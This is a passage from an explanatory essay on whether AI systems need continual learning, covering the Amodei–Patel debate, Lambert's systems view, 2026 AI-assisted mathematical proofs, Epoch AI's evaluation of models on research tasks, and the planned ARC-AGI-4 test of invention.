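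Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn on the job as well as the best human learners. Another commenter, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thought automated research would then quickly produce flexible learning. If they are right, developers could build very capable AI without on-the-job learning, and that AI would then develop it.

Experts are divided. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel. Patel disagrees with Sutton about the remedy. He argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitating people and learning from rewards complement each other, and that some future form of fine-tuning during use might give language models the missing ability.

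### Train broadly and read a lot

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the opposite view in February 2026 in Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential*. His argument has three steps:

1. Training on a broad enough range of tasks produces skills that extend to tasks outside that range.
2. A context of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read, and models do learn from it.
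3. Together, these "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

For the first step, Amodei relied on the history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and didn't generalise well, but GPT-2, which learned from a wide sample of the internet, did. He expected reinforcement learning to generalise better too, as developers extended it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

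Patel asked why models need so much more data than people if they can learn like people. Amodei answered that evolution has already shaped people's brains, while a model starts with random weights. He placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. This comparison makes the difference in data weaker evidence that models can't learn like people, though Amodei admitted that the difference remained a puzzle.

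Coding is Amodei's best example. A new engineer may need six months to get to know a large code base, whereas a model can read it into its context. Amodei said that Claude Code's lack of time at the company was not among the main complaints he heard about it. Patel objected that a code base is an unusually complete written record, which few other jobs have. When Patel brought up his video editors, Amodei replied that a model could study past interviews and the history of edits, and question the staff. This would recover much of what an editor knows, but not what was never recorded and no one can explain.

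The two also disagreed about what AI companies' spending implies. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had pointed out that companies were paying for simulated workplaces to teach models skills such as using a browser or Excel, and argued that this would make little sense if a humanlike learner were close. Amodei said the purpose was to help models generalise broadly, not to cover every skill. The spending suggests that in early 2026 it was cheaper or more reliable to teach common skills in advance. But companies also train new staff in Excel, even though people can learn on the job, so the spending doesn't show that models can't.

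Amodei said he didn't know for sure whether existing methods would be enough, and he described in-context learning as a little weaker and shorter-term than a person's learning on the job. He also saw a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning within a year or two. His company sells frozen models, so he has an interest in saying they are sufficient, but he still described what they lack.

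The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Patel's essay in 2025 on his blog, Interconnects. He called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and thought nobody had yet given a model the full written context of a job. His own blog posts, for example, totaled about 500,000 tokens by one model's estimate and would fit in an existing context window, but he had never tried giving them all to a model. He expected better memory and retrieval in 2026, and adaptation that felt rapid by 2027. He thought this would not be humanlike learning and didn't have to be, just as an airliner doesn't have to resemble a bird.

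The 2026 work on harnesses supports Lambert's view so far. Frieder's competition agent, for example, learned unfamiliar games using only its context and files. But these games last hours, and Patel's complaint is about what happens over six months. Lambert also conceded that his kind of continual learning might not produce the intelligence and autonomy that some AI leaders call superintelligence, so his position does not answer the argument about discovery.

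### Some adaptation or new weights?

The arguments differ in what they would establish if their premises were true:

| Argument | Must something change during use? | Must the weights change during use? |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, endless discovery | Yes, unless the change comes from new versions of the model | No |
| ARC Prize, acquiring any skill | Yes | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, long-term memory | Yes, and it must last | Only if files don't count as the system's memory |
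| Silver and Sutton, new experience | Not if developers can gather the experience before release | No |
| Sutton and Javed, the big world | Yes | Only if context can't support new concepts |
| Patel, the employee | Yes, over months | Only for what nobody can write down |

The case for some adaptation is strong, and it doesn't depend on any one definition of open-ended intelligence. A system that has never seen a company's files or a new colleague's habits has to take in that information somehow. The case for changing the weights depends on two claims about what text can do, and both could prove false as models get better at writing and using notes.

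A machine can learn without neural network weights. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network. For each puzzle, it searches for short programs that account for the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. That score is far below those of the best language models, but AlexNot worked out every rule it found while attempting the puzzle.

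### Proofs from a single prompt

In 2026, AI systems made discoveries that many people would have expected to take a lifetime of learning. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

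On about 9% of the problems, the model produced something new from a single request, without anyone coaching it for months or correcting its drafts. These results seriously challenge the view that a model without continual learning can only repeat what people already know.

These results are less informative about whether the model learned anything along the way. After a single prompt, the model could have gone straight to a proof, or it could have tried and abandoned fifty approaches, with each failure shaping the next attempt. The second would count as learning within an episode. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published full records of these runs, or a comparison in which the model had to work without access to its earlier attempts, so it is unclear how much learning the results involved.

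*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. Even at ten tokens a line, that is 170 million tokens, or 85 times a context window of two million. The proof could not have fit in a single context, so the work must have relied on results saved outside the context. A lemma proved early and used later is accumulated knowledge, much like a skill in Voyager's library.

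People may have done part of the learning. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the project until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It is also unclear whether Claude's weights stayed the same throughout.

The proofs aren't evidence against the big world hypothesis, which is about facts that an agent can learn only by observation, such as how a motor wears out or what a colleague is thinking. Mathematics doesn't require such facts, and unlimited reasoning could work out even whether Lean would accept a proof.

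A model can be much better at one of the two abilities than the other. In July, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about using loops to cover every link of a network exactly twice. Yet at the time, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82. Sol kept losing its earlier reasoning in the official runs, but it finished all six levels when OpenAI's harness preserved that reasoning.

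The proofs also show only part of what open-endedness requires under Hughes and colleagues' definition. People posed the problems, some of them over a century ago, whereas a fully open-ended mathematician would also come up with new questions worth asking. According to Faisal, ARC Prize concluded that frontier AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. Hughes and colleagues similarly argued that AlphaGo's discoveries interested people largely because people had invented the game.

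Their other condition is that observers can learn from the output. A 17-million-line proof is too long for anyone to read. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version, which is still longer than most books but gives mathematicians a realistic chance of understanding why the proof works.

### Familiar ideas and first attempts

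Models did much worse at research without a proof checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

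In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Reliance on first attempts is the finding most relevant to learning during use. An agent that stops at its first attempt has nothing to learn from, even if it could have learned from a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its provider adapter, so it can evidently revise its ideas when feedback from a game contradicts them. In Epoch's tasks, the model got no signal that a first draft was mediocre and would have had to notice this itself.

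The models' preference for their own work suggests that they often can't assess it reliably, a weakness Greenblatt described in 2025. Updating the weights wouldn't fix this, because a model that trained on the work it judged best would reinforce its own mistakes.

Epoch's results don't show how much of the gap between the models and its employees is due to the models' lack of experience. The employees have had months to learn what Epoch considers a good question or a clear chart, while each model started with only the task description. A talented new researcher might also fall short on the first day. The models' reuse of old ideas looks more like a lack of imagination, which six months at Epoch might not fix.

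The contrast with mathematics fits a doubt Amodei had expressed to Patel in February. He was almost certain that AI would master tasks with checkable answers, and slightly less certain about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, discovering something like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. A system that can check its answers can make up for weak judgement with thousands of attempts, but one that can't must judge which attempt is worth pursuing, a skill people seem to acquire largely through experience.

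### A test for new ideas

ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, is meant to test invention. In September, ARC Prize wrote that it was looking into ways to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Faisal reports that the organisers call the test's target the "invention gap". Case and Danger also describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, and have sketched how AlexNot might take part.

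Such a test will be difficult to design. The earlier ARC puzzles had correct answers, and the games had levels to finish. A new idea has no correct answer to compare it with, so the test needs another way to distinguish inventions from nonsense, and developers can then train their systems to satisfy whatever rule it uses. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the scoring rule would be the observer, and a system could be open-ended for that observer but not for people.

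Any benchmark also has to end, but AdA kept producing new behaviour for about a month, so a one-day test would not have revealed its limit. The benchmark's design will also determine whether a high score depends on learning on the fly. If every task starts from a cleared context, a frozen model could pass by using good ideas from training and a long search. If later tasks require the system to build on its own earlier inventions, it would have to store them, and researchers could then compare storing them as text with storing them in weights.
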